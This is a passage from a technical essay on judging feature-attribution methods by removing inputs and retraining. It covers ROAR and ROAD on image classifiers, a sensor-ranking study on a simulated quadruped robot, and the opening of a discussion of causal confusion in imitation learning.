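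"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" fitted a least-squares model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carry no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until those 12, which made up 75% of the features, were gone and informative ones were being removed.

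The formula suggests why the original model broke down. The shared noise is usually much larger than the signal, and a least-squares model cancels it by giving weight to the other 12 features, which measure $\eta$ well. Without them, the cancellation fails. The fitted model did depend on those features, even though a retrained model can do the task without them by comparing the four informative features with one another. So the ranking was a poor guide to what the task requires, but the fall without retraining was not just an artefact of strange inputs.

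### Most attribution methods lose to random

On real images the results were poor for the best-known methods. These are the ImageNet accuracies after removing the top-ranked 90% of pixels and retraining:

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.41 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to gradients | 11.09 |
| Random | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 |
| Gradients | 66.75 |
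| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as it works back through the network. It did slightly better than random selection when 10% of pixels were masked, but at higher fractions all three basic methods removed less of the useful information than random selection did, on all three image collections. Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, a method called SmoothGrad, didn't help much. Squaring the 15 scores before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared) or taking their variance (VarGrad) did help.

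Part of the explanation is that the basic methods give signed scores and ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) shows that such pixels can be very informative. Suppose a patch of grey fur raises a network's output for "husky" but raises its output for "wolf" more. Once the network converts its outputs to probabilities, the fur lowers the probability of "husky" and gets a negative score. After ROAR removes the best evidence for "husky", the fur may be the best clue left, and the retrained network learns to use it.

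Ranking by absolute value removes this problem. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone lifted the basic methods slightly above random. The basic methods still trailed the two best methods by about 50 points, a gap that the sign of the scores can't explain.

Cai and colleagues also propose keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, then retraining only the network's final layer. This is about a hundred times faster than retraining the whole network, and it leaves most of the network being explained unchanged. Hooker and colleagues had tried keeping pixels with full retraining and found that it hardly distinguished between ranking methods.

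### The retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they test is not the one the attribution method explained. They argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network.

If no network can get above 11% accuracy without a certain set of pixels, then a network with 76% accuracy must be using some of them. In practice, the experimenter knows only that five networks failed to get above 11%. The same inference holds for any set of pixels whose removal causes a large drop in accuracy, however the experimenter chose the set. It shows that the original network used something in the set, but not which pixels it used or whether the attribution method detected that use.

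When accuracy does not drop, the masked pixels may be redundant, like the copied features in the regression. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to fall suddenly once the last redundant copy is masked, so they test masking several fractions of the pixels.

On real data, removing the top-ranked features may not cause a sharp drop in accuracy. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) applied ROAR to networks that predicted house prices in Bangalore and the results of electron collisions at CERN. They ranked features by SHAP and by integrated gradients and retrained five times at each fraction of features removed. The error rose in nearly a straight line, so removing features at the top of the ranking reduced accuracy about as much as removing those at the bottom. They write that either both methods had failed to find the important features or most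 features could be replaced by combinations of others. Ranking by signed scores, which they had intended as a weak control, did nearly as well as ranking by absolute scores.

### Two pixels

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a workshop paper, question the step from a good ROAR score to a good attribution method. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing a signal cannot add information about where it came from. Let $X$ be the image, $A$ the attribution map (the scores of all its pixels), and $Z$ the classifier and attribution method that produced the map. If $\tilde A$ is a version of the map processed without access to anything but the map itself, then

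$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If ROAR scores measured how much a map reveals about the classifier, such processing could never improve them.

Their counterexample has images of two pixels, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each an independent fair coin flip with value 0 or 1. The label is $Y=X_1$, so the second pixel is useless. $Z$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability and determines which pixel the map marks as more important:

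$$A=(2,1)\ \text{if}\ Z=1,\qquad A=(1,2)\ \text{if}\ Z=2 .$$

ROAR removes half the pixels by setting the higher-scoring of the two to zero. If $Z=1$, the image becomes $(0,X_2)$ and a retrained classifier can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%. If $Z=2$, the image becomes $(X_1,0)$, which still contains the label, so its accuracy is 100%. The average accuracy is 75%.

Now replace the two scores with their sum and their sum minus a small number $\varepsilon$:

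$$\tilde A=(A_1+A_2,\;A_1+A_2-\varepsilon)=(3,\;3-\varepsilon).$$

Processing turns both original maps into the same map. The original map revealed $Z$ completely, which is one bit of information, while the processed map reveals nothing about it. The first pixel now always has the higher score, so ROAR always removes it and accuracy falls to 50%. The ROAR score therefore improves, even though the map has lost all its information about the classifier.

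The example depends on processing that happens to favour the useful pixel. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the first score instead would make ROAR remove the useless pixel every time, and accuracy would be 100%. The counterexample proves that a less informative map can get a better score, but not that this usually happens. It also shows that ROAR can give the worst possible score to a map that correctly reports which pixel a classifier relies on. This would happen if the classifier relied on the second pixel, which would make it right half the time.

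### Blurred maps and missing rectangles

Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before running ROAR to see how often this improved the score. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. They tested nine kinds of map, including two controls, on three image collections and removed 10, 30 or 50% of the pixels, which gave 81 comparisons. A Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of them. Max-pooling, which replaces each pixel's attribution score with the highest one nearby, did so in 74. These counts ignore the size of the differences, some of which were small, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

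They trace the effect to the shape of the masks. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, they removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area, and retrained:

| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels (%) | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Accuracy, one rectangle (%) | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

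Masking a rectangle lowers a retrained classifier's accuracy far more than masking scattered random pixels, though neither mask is based on a network. The rectangle removes neighbouring pixels together, so none remain nearby to provide similar information. An attribution method can therefore score much better than random masking just by producing compact masks.

This may be why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods spread their removals more widely over the image. Song and colleagues measured blurriness by total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar scores. Across attribution methods, a linear fit to total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed.

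Some of the 76 improvements may have come from the blur averaging out noise, which can produce a better ranking of the pixels from the same information. The data processing inequality allows this, since it limits how much information a map contains, not how well the map orders the pixels. But random rectangles contain no information, and they would still beat integrated gradients by a wide margin. Song and colleagues don't recommend giving up ROAR, but they suggest reporting total variation next to the scores. Adding random rectangles as a control would be another simple precaution.

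### Masks that give away the label

The mask itself can also reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible attribution method marks the object's pixels, and ROAR greys them out. The retrained network can then infer the label from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the method a bad score even though it marked the right pixels.

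*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had already identified the same flaw in systems where one network selects features and a second makes a prediction from them. As *Hide&Seek* (2026) summarises the result, the selecting network can encode the class in the mask by using one position for each class. A subtler code is possible when one feature determines which of the others matter. The choice of the others then reveals that feature's value, so the selection can leave it out even though the prediction depends on it.

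Rong and colleagues separate the leak from the information that ROAR is meant to measure. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what we want to measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third is the class information the mask would still add once the masked image is known. When every removed pixel has the same grey value, a network can read the mask off the image, so the third term is close to zero and the leak from the mask's shape counts in full.

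The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for one trained on the full images. The leak also affected how methods ranked. Among four variants of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version ranked worst when the experimenters removed the most important pixels first, and best when they started with the least important.

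### ROAD: hiding the mask

RemOve And Debias (ROAD) makes the mask hard for a network to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't spot the averaging.

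With this filling, the ranking of eight attribution methods depended much less on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. The rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.84 instead of 0.15 when the most important pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is unnecessary. Skipping it cuts the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

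But without retraining, the benchmark again measures only the drop in accuracy when pixels are removed at evaluation time. The two versions rank the methods in the same order but differ on how much information is lost. With the top 90% of pixels removed, as ranked by integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, and the same filling used in both versions, accuracy was 60% with retraining and 25% without it. Skipping retraining therefore leaves much of the original problem of testing the model on unfamiliar inputs.

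ROAD does not remove the preference for compact masks either. In Song and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that ROAD is no more consistent than simple baselines across a wider variety of models and data sets.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes EVAL-X, another way to keep masks from leaking the label. It trains a single evaluator network on inputs with random masks, chosen independently of the input. Because these masks are unrelated to the label, using them would not help the evaluator predict it during training. The same network can evaluate any selection of features, but it is still not the network that the attribution method explained.

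### One mask for every observation

Studies of agents usually hide the same feature in every observation. The mask $M$ is then a constant and carries no information, so both mask terms in the equation are zero, leaving only the information in the remaining features. **A fixed mask can't leak the label**, or in an agent's case the right action. The leak would return if an experimenter instead hid each observation's top-ranked feature. In cart-pole, for example, if the pole's angle ranked first only when the pole leaned far, and was hidden only in those states, the agent could infer from the missing angle that the pole was leaning.

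Averaging absolute scores, as in the protocol described earlier, also removes the problem with negative scores. Mask shape still matters. An agent's sensors may have no pixel grid to blur, but they come in groups whose members can stand in for one another. Hiding every sensor on one leg of a robot may do more harm than hiding the same number scattered over its body, just as masking a rectangle does more harm than masking scattered pixels. If the top-ranked features form such a group and the random control sets don't, the ranking can look good for that reason alone, so some of the control sets should be groups chosen at random.

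Fixed masks are already common for data in tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, averaged attribution scores over all the rows of two data sets, one on income and one on credit card defaults, then set the top-ranked columns to their means in every row and retrained the model with four seeds. Five attribution methods gave almost equal results. On the income data, accuracy averaged about 79% as the share of removed columns went from zero to half, compared with 81.5% for the full model. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. But the published comparison has no random ranking, so the columns may share so much information that almost any ranking would have done as well.

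The same methods differed much more on artificial data, where the formula that generated the data gives the correct scores for each row. In a task with interacting features, the average rank correlation with those scores was 0.53 for the paper's method and 0.23 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each data point. In the retraining test on the income data, LIME did slightly better than the paper's method. Averaging over rows and retraining hid a large difference in how well the two methods explained individual rows.

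The argument from two pixels also applies to fixed masks. The processed map in that example removes the same pixel from every image, so it is a fixed mask, and it causes the largest possible drop while containing no information about any classifier. Similarly, someone who knows the physics of cart-pole could choose to mask the pole's angle without looking at a trained policy. Retraining without the angle would cause the same drop as if an attribution method had chosen it.

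## A walking robot: retraining on the sensors that attribution ranked highest

Each of a robot's sensors measures the same quantity at every moment, so an experimenter can hide the same ones throughout training. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this with a simulated walking robot in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*. They ranked its inputs with integrated gradients, then trained some new policies on only the highest-ranked inputs and others on only the lowest-ranked.

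The robot was the A1, a four-legged machine about the size of a small dog, with three motors in each leg. It learned balance recovery (standing up after a fall), trotting and bounding. At each time step, the policy chose a target angle for each of the 12 joints, and a simple controller converted the difference between the target and actual angles into motor torque.

Policies with every input received 64 numbers of nine types:

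| Type of feedback | Numbers | How a real robot gets it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 12 | motor encoders | high |
| Gravity vector | 3 | inertial sensor | high |
| Base linear velocity | 3 | estimate from leg movement and acceleration | high |
| Base angular velocity | 3 | inertial sensor | high |
| Joint velocities | 12 | motor encoders | low |
| Joint torques | 12 | torque sensors | low |
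| Foot positions | 12 | calculation from joint angles | low |
| Foot contacts | 4 | force sensors in the feet | low |
| Base position | 3 | camera and inertial sensor | low |

The base is the robot's trunk. The gravity vector is the direction of "down" relative to the trunk, so it gives the policy the robot's tilt. The inertial sensor, or IMU, measures acceleration and rotation.

### How they scored the sensors

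Yu and colleagues trained twelve policies for trotting, twelve for bounding and four for balance recovery. At every time step, they computed integrated gradients for each of the 64 inputs, using a zero baseline and 25 integration steps. They averaged the scores over the whole motion, combined the scores for inputs of each type, and expressed each result as a share of the total. Four types, which make up only 21 of the 64 inputs, received about 80% of the total.

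The same four sensor types ranked highest when the robot trotted and bounded over blocks up to 3 cm high, with ten random seeds for each gait, and when it took one, two or five strides a second. Replacing the foot-contact signal with measured contact forces didn't change the conclusion either.

Averaging over a whole motion can hide a sensor that matters only briefly. In balance recovery, the gravity vector scored highest while the robot rolled over, and the joint positions scored highest while it stood up. In trotting and bounding, joint positions and linear velocity alternated as the highest-scoring inputs within each stride. If a policy used foot contacts only just after a stumble, their average score would be low even if the robot depended on them heavily at that moment.

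The zero baseline also suits the gravity vector poorly, because that vector always has length 1 and so is never zero. While the robot is upright, the vector's vertical component stays close to −1. A network can treat such an input as a constant, and integrated gradients may then give it a substantial score even though it carries almost no information. Retraining is a useful check here, because a new policy trained without a constant input can perform just as well.

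### What happened after retraining

The "key" inputs given to the new policies depended on the task. For balance recovery, Yu and colleagues kept only the gravity vector and joint positions. For trotting they added linear velocity, and for bounding they used all four key types. Trotting and bounding policies also received a phase signal, which shows how far the robot is through its stride. A third group of policies received only the five low-ranked types, again with the phase signal for trotting and bounding.

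The results below are percentages of what policies with all nine types achieved.

| Skill | Key inputs: overall performance | Low-ranked inputs: forward velocity | Low-ranked inputs: heading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance recovery | 94.7 | – | – |
| Trotting | 99.1 | 11.7 | 57.3 |
| Bounding | 93.7 | 5.9 | 57.3 |

The first column of results isn't directly comparable with the other two. Overall performance combines five measures, which for the gaits are torque, forward velocity, heading, body height and body orientation. A robot that stood still could average about 0.7 out of 1, because it would use little torque and keep its trunk level at the right height. Forward velocity is therefore more informative for the low-input policies. The target speeds were 0.5 metres per second for trotting and 1.0 for bounding. If the full-input policies reached these speeds, the low-input robots moved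 at about 6 cm per second in both gaits.

Their heading scores were little better than chance. The score is $(c+1)/2$, where $c$ is the average cosine of the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the desired one. A robot that drifted in random directions would score about 0.5.

In balance recovery, by contrast, one selected policy with only the low-ranked inputs performed about as well as the full-input and key-input policies. But training on only the low-ranked inputs succeeded less often. Yu and colleagues call the drop in success rate substantial but don't give a number in the main article.

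The error bars in these comparisons come from ten test scenarios rather than ten training runs, so they don't include variation between training seeds. The gap between 99% and 12% would probably remain after retraining with new seeds, but the gap between 94.7% and 100% might not.

### One set is enough, another is not

The retraining shows that the key inputs are sufficient for trotting and bounding and the low-ranked ones are not, at least with this training procedure. This strongly supports the ranking as a whole. The low-ranked set is about twice as large (43 numbers against 21), so the number of inputs doesn't explain why the key inputs did better.

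The result doesn't show that each key sensor is necessary, because the low-input policies lost all four key types at once. Perhaps they failed only because they lacked information about the robot's tilt, and would have trotted well with the gravity vector added. In that case, joint positions would be unnecessary despite their high score, as long as foot positions were available to replace them.

Some of the retrained policies are evidence that velocity inputs are not always necessary. The trotting policy reached 99.1% without angular velocity as an input, and the balance-recovery policy reached 94.7% without linear or angular velocity. Yet Yu and colleagues list both velocities among the essential states for quadruped locomotion in general. Based on their own experiments, "often useful" would be a better description of angular velocity.

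Establishing necessity would have required removing the four key types one at a time and retraining. The comparison between top and bottom shows that the ranking is better than its reverse, but not that it is better than a random choice. Training policies on random sets of four types would have helped to test that. There are 126 ways to choose four types from nine, and many besides the key set may work. For instance, a set with the gravity vector, angular velocity, joint velocities and foot positions contains much of the same information as the key set.

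Yu and colleagues also trained the robot to pace and gallop with the four key sensor types and the clock. It paced at 0.46 metres per second and galloped at 1.57. Neither gait had contributed to the ranking, so the claim that these inputs are sufficient extends to new skills. The new gaits were similar to the first three skills, though, and fell within the region those skills had covered in a two-dimensional map of the robot's movements.

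Some of the same researchers later started from this set in *Discovery of skill-switching criteria for learning agile quadruped locomotion*, which cites the earlier ranking and gives its policies exactly those four sensor types and a phase signal. This is a sensible use of a sufficiency result, since a designer usually wants a set of sensors that works and has less need to know whether other sets would work too.

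### Different starting poses and a clock

The key-input policies also had the advantage of starting each training episode from one of a few poses that the experimenters had designed: five for balance recovery, six for trotting and four for bounding. The full-input policies started from random poses. Many random poses are unbalanced or far from anything the robot does while trotting, so much of the early experience is wasted.

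The headline percentages therefore combine the effect of removing inputs with the effect of better starting poses. If removing inputs lowered the trotting policy's performance by 10 percentage points and the designed poses raised it by 9, the measured loss would be only 1 point. The key inputs would still be sufficient when the robot starts from good poses, but the measured loss would understate the effect of removing the others.

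Separating the effect of the inputs from that of the starting poses takes two comparisons, one that changes only the inputs and one that changes only the poses. Supplementary Figure 10 is the control for this, with curves for three training conditions and five training sessions in each. Three conditions can be enough if the two comparisons share one. For example, policies trained with all inputs from designed poses could be compared with policies trained with only the key inputs from the same poses, and with policies trained with all inputs from random poses.

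However, three conditions can't cover all four combinations of inputs and poses, so we can't tell from them whether designed poses help one group of policies more than the other. Yu and colleagues don't describe the curves in words, and the 94.7%, 99.1% and 93.7% come from the comparison in which both the inputs and the poses changed.

Every trotting and bounding policy also received a clock, given as two numbers, $\sin 2\pi\phi$ and $\cos 2\pi\phi$, where $\phi$ goes from 0 to 1 over each stride. Yu and colleagues left the clock out of the ranking because it isn't a sensor reading. When they scored it, it received 28% of the total for trotting and 38% for bounding, more than any type of feedback. The four key types' 80% is therefore a share of the total without the clock. With the clock included, their share is roughly 58% for trotting and 50% for bounding.

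Yu and colleagues report that the robot fails to learn a cyclic motion without the clock, the input with the highest score. They never hid the clock when comparing key and low-ranked inputs, so the key inputs were shown to be sufficient only together with an external rhythm. A policy without a clock would have to work out the phase of its stride from its own body, and foot contacts, which ranked low, are an obvious signal for that. They also suggest that load feedback might become more important if sensory signals could adjust the clock.

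### Why they preferred scores to removal

Yu and colleagues give two main reasons for ranking sensors by attribution rather than by ablation, which means removing an input and measuring the loss. The first is that ablation shows whether a sensor matters but not how much it matters relative to all the others. The second is that attribution can score every sensor after a single successful training session, whereas ablation requires repeated training.

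The first reason is only partly right. The drop in performance after retraining without a sensor does measure how much that sensor matters to the training procedure. But when sensors overlap, the drops from removing them one at a time don't add up to a meaningful total, as the regression with two correlated features showed. Attribution scores can always be converted to percentages that sum to 100%, but those percentages aren't shares of performance.

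The better argument for attribution is that it can reduce the number of training runs needed. The ranking was based on 28 policies, and repeating those 28 training runs without each of the nine sensor types in turn would have taken another 252. The study instead used attribution to choose a few sets of sensors to test.

They also appeal to implementation invariance, an axiom that integrated gradients satisfies. Under this axiom, two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. They conclude that the relevant inputs don't depend on how someone builds the network. The axiom is correct, but two training runs with different seeds almost never produce networks with identical outputs. The stability of the ranking across their trained policies is better evidence for the conclusion than the axiom.

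### How a policy rebuilds a missing sensor

A robot's geometry makes some of its sensor readings exact functions of others. Foot positions are the clearest case in the A1 study. The joint angles, the length of each leg segment and the tilt of the trunk determine where the feet are relative to the trunk. The key inputs include the joint angles and the gravity vector, which gives the tilt, and the segment lengths are fixed, so these inputs are enough to calculate the foot positions. Retraining without foot positions should therefore reduce performance only slightly, even if the original policies used them heavily.

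Velocities are tied together too. Let $q$ be the three joint angles of one leg and $p(q)$ the position of its foot relative to the trunk. Let $v$ and $\omega$ be the trunk's linear and angular velocity. While the foot is planted and doesn't slip, its velocity over the ground is zero:

$$v+\omega\times p(q)+J(q)\,\dot q=0,$$

where $\dot q$ is the joint velocities and the matrix $J(q)$ converts them into the velocity of the foot relative to the trunk. If the policy knows the joint angles, the joint velocities and $\omega$, it can solve this for the trunk's linear velocity $v$. If it knows $v$ instead, it can solve for the joint velocities of that leg, because there are three equations and three joints (except in a few poses, such as with the leg fully stretched).

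The equation treats linear velocity and joint velocities alike, but the attribution ranking classes linear velocity as a key input and joint velocities as dispensable. Designers of other robots have made the opposite choice. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) describes a policy that receives joint velocities, angular velocity and the gravity vector but not linear velocity, because linear velocity estimates drift on such a small body. The policy also receives its three previous actions to make up for the missing input.

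*STRIDE* (2026) goes further, training humanoid robots to walk without using the trunk's measured linear velocity in either the policy's inputs or the reward. The policy still gets joint velocities, angular velocity and acceleration. This isn't a clean retraining test, since the reward changed along with the inputs, but it does show that learning to walk does not in general require measured linear velocity.

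A policy can also infer tilt from joint angles while the robot's feet are on the ground. A humanoid standing with both soles flat can only lean forward by bending its ankles or lifting its heels, so its ankle angles reveal much of its tilt. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) tested this with three groups of walking policies and five seeds. Joint positions and velocities were the only sensor readings all three groups shared. The first group also received the IMU's gravity and angular velocity readings and the previous action, the second received the previous action but no IMU readings, and the third received neither. All of the policies learned to walk in simulation and transferred to the real robot.

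Whether a sensor can be replaced depends on what the robot is doing, so this result is compatible with the gravity vector's high score on the A1, where the task was different. A robot lying on its back has no feet on the ground, so its joint angles alone aren't enough to determine which way is up. The gravity vector scored highest in exactly this phase of balance recovery.

The same kind of geometry may explain how a policy with only low-ranked inputs learned to recover its balance at all. Yu and colleagues measured foot positions in a frame that turns with the robot's heading. If that frame stays level, feet above the trunk mean the robot is upside down. The low-ranked foot positions would then give a rough estimate of the gravity vector.

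History offers another way to rebuild a missing reading. A policy that remembers the last position $x_{t-1}$ can estimate a velocity as

$$\hat v_t=\frac{x_t-x_{t-1}}{\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between readings. The estimate amplifies measurement noise. If each position has an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the velocity has an error of $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\Delta t$. With 25 readings a second, an error of 1 mm in position becomes 3.5 cm per second in velocity, which a trotting robot could tolerate. An error of 1 cm becomes 35 cm per second, which would swamp a target speed of 50. Simulated sensors can be perfect, so a retraining test in simulation may find a sensor redundant that a real robot would miss.

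Yu and colleagues trained a balance-recovery policy on current readings and readings from 0.16 and 0.32 seconds earlier, and the current readings received much higher attribution scores. This result applies to a policy that had both, which could neglect the older readings because the current ones included the velocities it needed. A policy trained without those velocities might well rely on the older readings.

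There is some direct evidence that trained networks carry estimates of things they can't sense. *SleepWalking* (2026) studied policies for "blind" robots, which walk without seeing the terrain. It froze each policy and fitted a linear model to the policy's internal activity to see which quantities the linear model could recover. Near the output, the linear model could still recover the network's reconstruction of the ground heights around the robot, with an $R^2$ of 0.72 on a quadruped and 0.92 on a humanoid (1 would be perfect recovery).

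The true terrain was harder to recover than the reconstruction, and for one measure of step edges on the quadruped, the linear model did worse than predicting the average. So the network's estimate of the terrain was imperfect. Recovering a quantity from a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. But these results make it quite plausible that a policy trained without a sensor ends up using an internal substitute.

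### Removing one sensor at a time

*Acrobotics* (2025) comes closer to testing which inputs are necessary, because it retrained a quadruped with one input at a time replaced by zeros throughout training. The task was an obstacle course adapted from the Barkour benchmark, and performance deteriorated quickly without the trunk's linear velocity, the joint positions or the previous action.

Two of these three are also among the A1's key inputs, which is a useful agreement between different methods on different tasks. The third, the previous action, was not among the nine types on the A1. On a robot whose motors move toward target angles, it can work somewhat like a force sensor, because a joint that lags far behind its target is probably pushing against something.

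*Acrobotics* provides weaker evidence about the inputs it found harmless to remove. It counted a loss as significant only if the Barkour score fell outside the full-input policy's 90% prediction interval, 0.73 to 0.97. A retrained policy that scored 0.74 would have counted as unaffected. With an interval that wide, the test could detect only large losses, so "no significant impact" mostly means that the policy didn't collapse.

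Zeroing the same sensor after training has a different effect. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* describes a controller trained with a working forward-velocity reading. When the experimenters set that reading to zero, the robot walked faster and faster until it fell over. A zero normally meant that the robot was standing still, so the controller kept speeding it up. This is strong evidence of how the controller used the reading, but there is no reason for a controller trained from the start with only zeros to respond this way.

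The value of a sensor also depends on which others the robot has. Foot contacts ranked low on the A1, whose policies also received all the joint angles. *Ground contact and reaction force sensing for linear policy control* (2025) tested foot sensing in policies with far fewer other inputs. It trained linear policies for a quadruped on terrain up to 10.4 cm high, with three sets of inputs: IMU readings alone, IMU readings with foot contacts, and IMU readings with contact forces. Adding either kind of foot sensing to the IMU readings improved survival time and distance.

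Policies with foot contacts completed the full 100 metres most often, while policies with contact forces were slower but less likely to fall. Which input ranks higher therefore depends on whether distance or survival is measured. The terrain was also more than three times as high as the blocks in the A1 study, which may have made sensing the ground more useful.

### Missing information or harder learning

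A policy can fail without a sensor because the remaining inputs don't contain what it needs, or because training didn't find out how to use them. It's possible to write the two explanations as separate parts of the retraining drop. Let $J^*_{\text{full}}$ be the best expected return that any policy with all inputs could reach, and $J^*_{-S}$ the best that any policy without the inputs in $S$ could reach. Let $\bar J_{\text{full}}$ and $\bar J_{-S}$ be the averages that training actually produces. Then

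$$\bar J_{\text{full}}-\bar J_{-S}=\underbrace{\big(J^*_{\text{full}}-J^*_{-S}\big)}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{\big[(J^*_{-S}-\bar J_{-S})-(J^*_{\text{full}}-\bar J_{\text{full}})\big]}_{\text{change in learning difficulty}} .$$

The first part can't be negative, because a policy can always ignore an input. The second can be negative or positive. Removing an input sometimes makes learning easier, since the policy has less to sort through, and sometimes harder, since the policy must calculate something it used to read directly. The designed starting poses on the A1 affect only the second part, because they help training find good policies but don't change the information the sensors provide.

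The best illustration is balance recovery, where a policy with only the low-ranked inputs performed about as well as the others, so those inputs contained enough information. To use invented numbers, suppose a robot that has learned to stand up scores 0.9 and one that hasn't scores 0.3, whichever inputs it has. If training succeeds in 90% of runs with all inputs and 30% of runs without the key ones, the average scores are 0.84 and 0.48. The average drops by 0.36 only because learning is harder without the key inputs.

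Whether the key inputs are "necessary for training" here depends on the performance required. They aren't necessary for getting one good policy out of many attempts, but they might be necessary for most runs to succeed. An engineer who can train twenty policies and keep the best may care only about getting one good policy, but the success rate across runs matters to anyone who wants to know how the sensors affect learning.

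The trotting and bounding results with the low-ranked inputs are harder to interpret because those policies performed badly. The inputs included joint velocities, foot positions and foot contacts, from which a policy could probably roughly estimate its forward speed. But they may have lacked essential information about tilt, or the information may have been sufficient but too difficult to extract in the available training time. A failure to learn can't distinguish between these explanations, whereas a single success would show that the information was sufficient.

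An experimenter can try to produce such a success by making learning easier while keeping the policy's inputs masked. The simplest way is to train for longer or from better starting poses. Another is to give the hidden readings to the critic but not to the policy, so the critic can evaluate the robot's actions more accurately during training. The experimenter can also train the masked policy to copy a successful policy that has all the inputs, so it doesn't have to learn the gait by trial and error.

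If any of these policies trots, the low-ranked inputs contained enough information, and the original policy failed to learn how to use it. If they all fail, missing information becomes the more likely explanation, though copying a successful policy can also fail for other reasons.

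## Imitation learners that copy the last action: when removing an input helps

Hiding sensors from the walking robots either lowered their performance or made little difference. But an agent can do better without an input, even one that helps it predict the right action. The clearest examples come from imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards.

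The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. The experimenter records the expert's observations $x_i$ and actions $a_i$, and trains a policy to predict the actions by minimising

$$L(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi(x_i),a_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error on one example. This is ordinary supervised learning, as in the regression and the image classifiers. The policy never acts during training, so it gets no experience of the situations that its own mistakes would lead to.

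### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. Another, with the same architecture, learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake only when the light is on.

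An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this rule. Suppose the recordings contain ten images a second, and the driver starts or stops braking once every five seconds on average. The light shows what the driver did a moment ago, so a policy that copies it is right on 49 out of 50 images, or 98%. A policy that watches for pedestrians but sometimes misjudges distances might be right on 96%. The copying policy has the lower error, but it makes its mistakes when the driver reacts to something. On the road it starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

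The previous state of the road and the driver's previous action determine what the camera sees now, including where the pedestrian is and whether the light is on. The pedestrian's position affects the driver's next action, but the light does not. The light and the next action are still strongly correlated in the recordings because they share a common cause in that earlier state and action. Once the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so the light shows only what the policy just did.

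Switching the light on and off by hand and watching the driver's response would show that the light has no effect on the driver. De Haan and colleagues call a policy's failure to separate the expert's real reasons from such correlates "causal misidentification", though "causal confusion", from their title, became the common name. In terms of the three causal questions at the start, the light causes the cloned policy's action but not the demonstrator's.

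Recordings alone may not be enough to distinguish the inputs an expert uses from those that only correlate with its actions. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shared with the expert's next action in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The two inputs the expert used shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with its action, and the previous action shared 0.654. A standard method for finding causes is to check which inputs still share information with the action once the past is known. Here all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action almost completely determine the car's current state, so this method would have indicated that the expert used none of its inputs.

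### The same demonstrations with and without the last action

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained cloned policies on five tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, one group of policies received the expert's previous action as an input and the other did not. Both groups had the same demonstrations and architecture.

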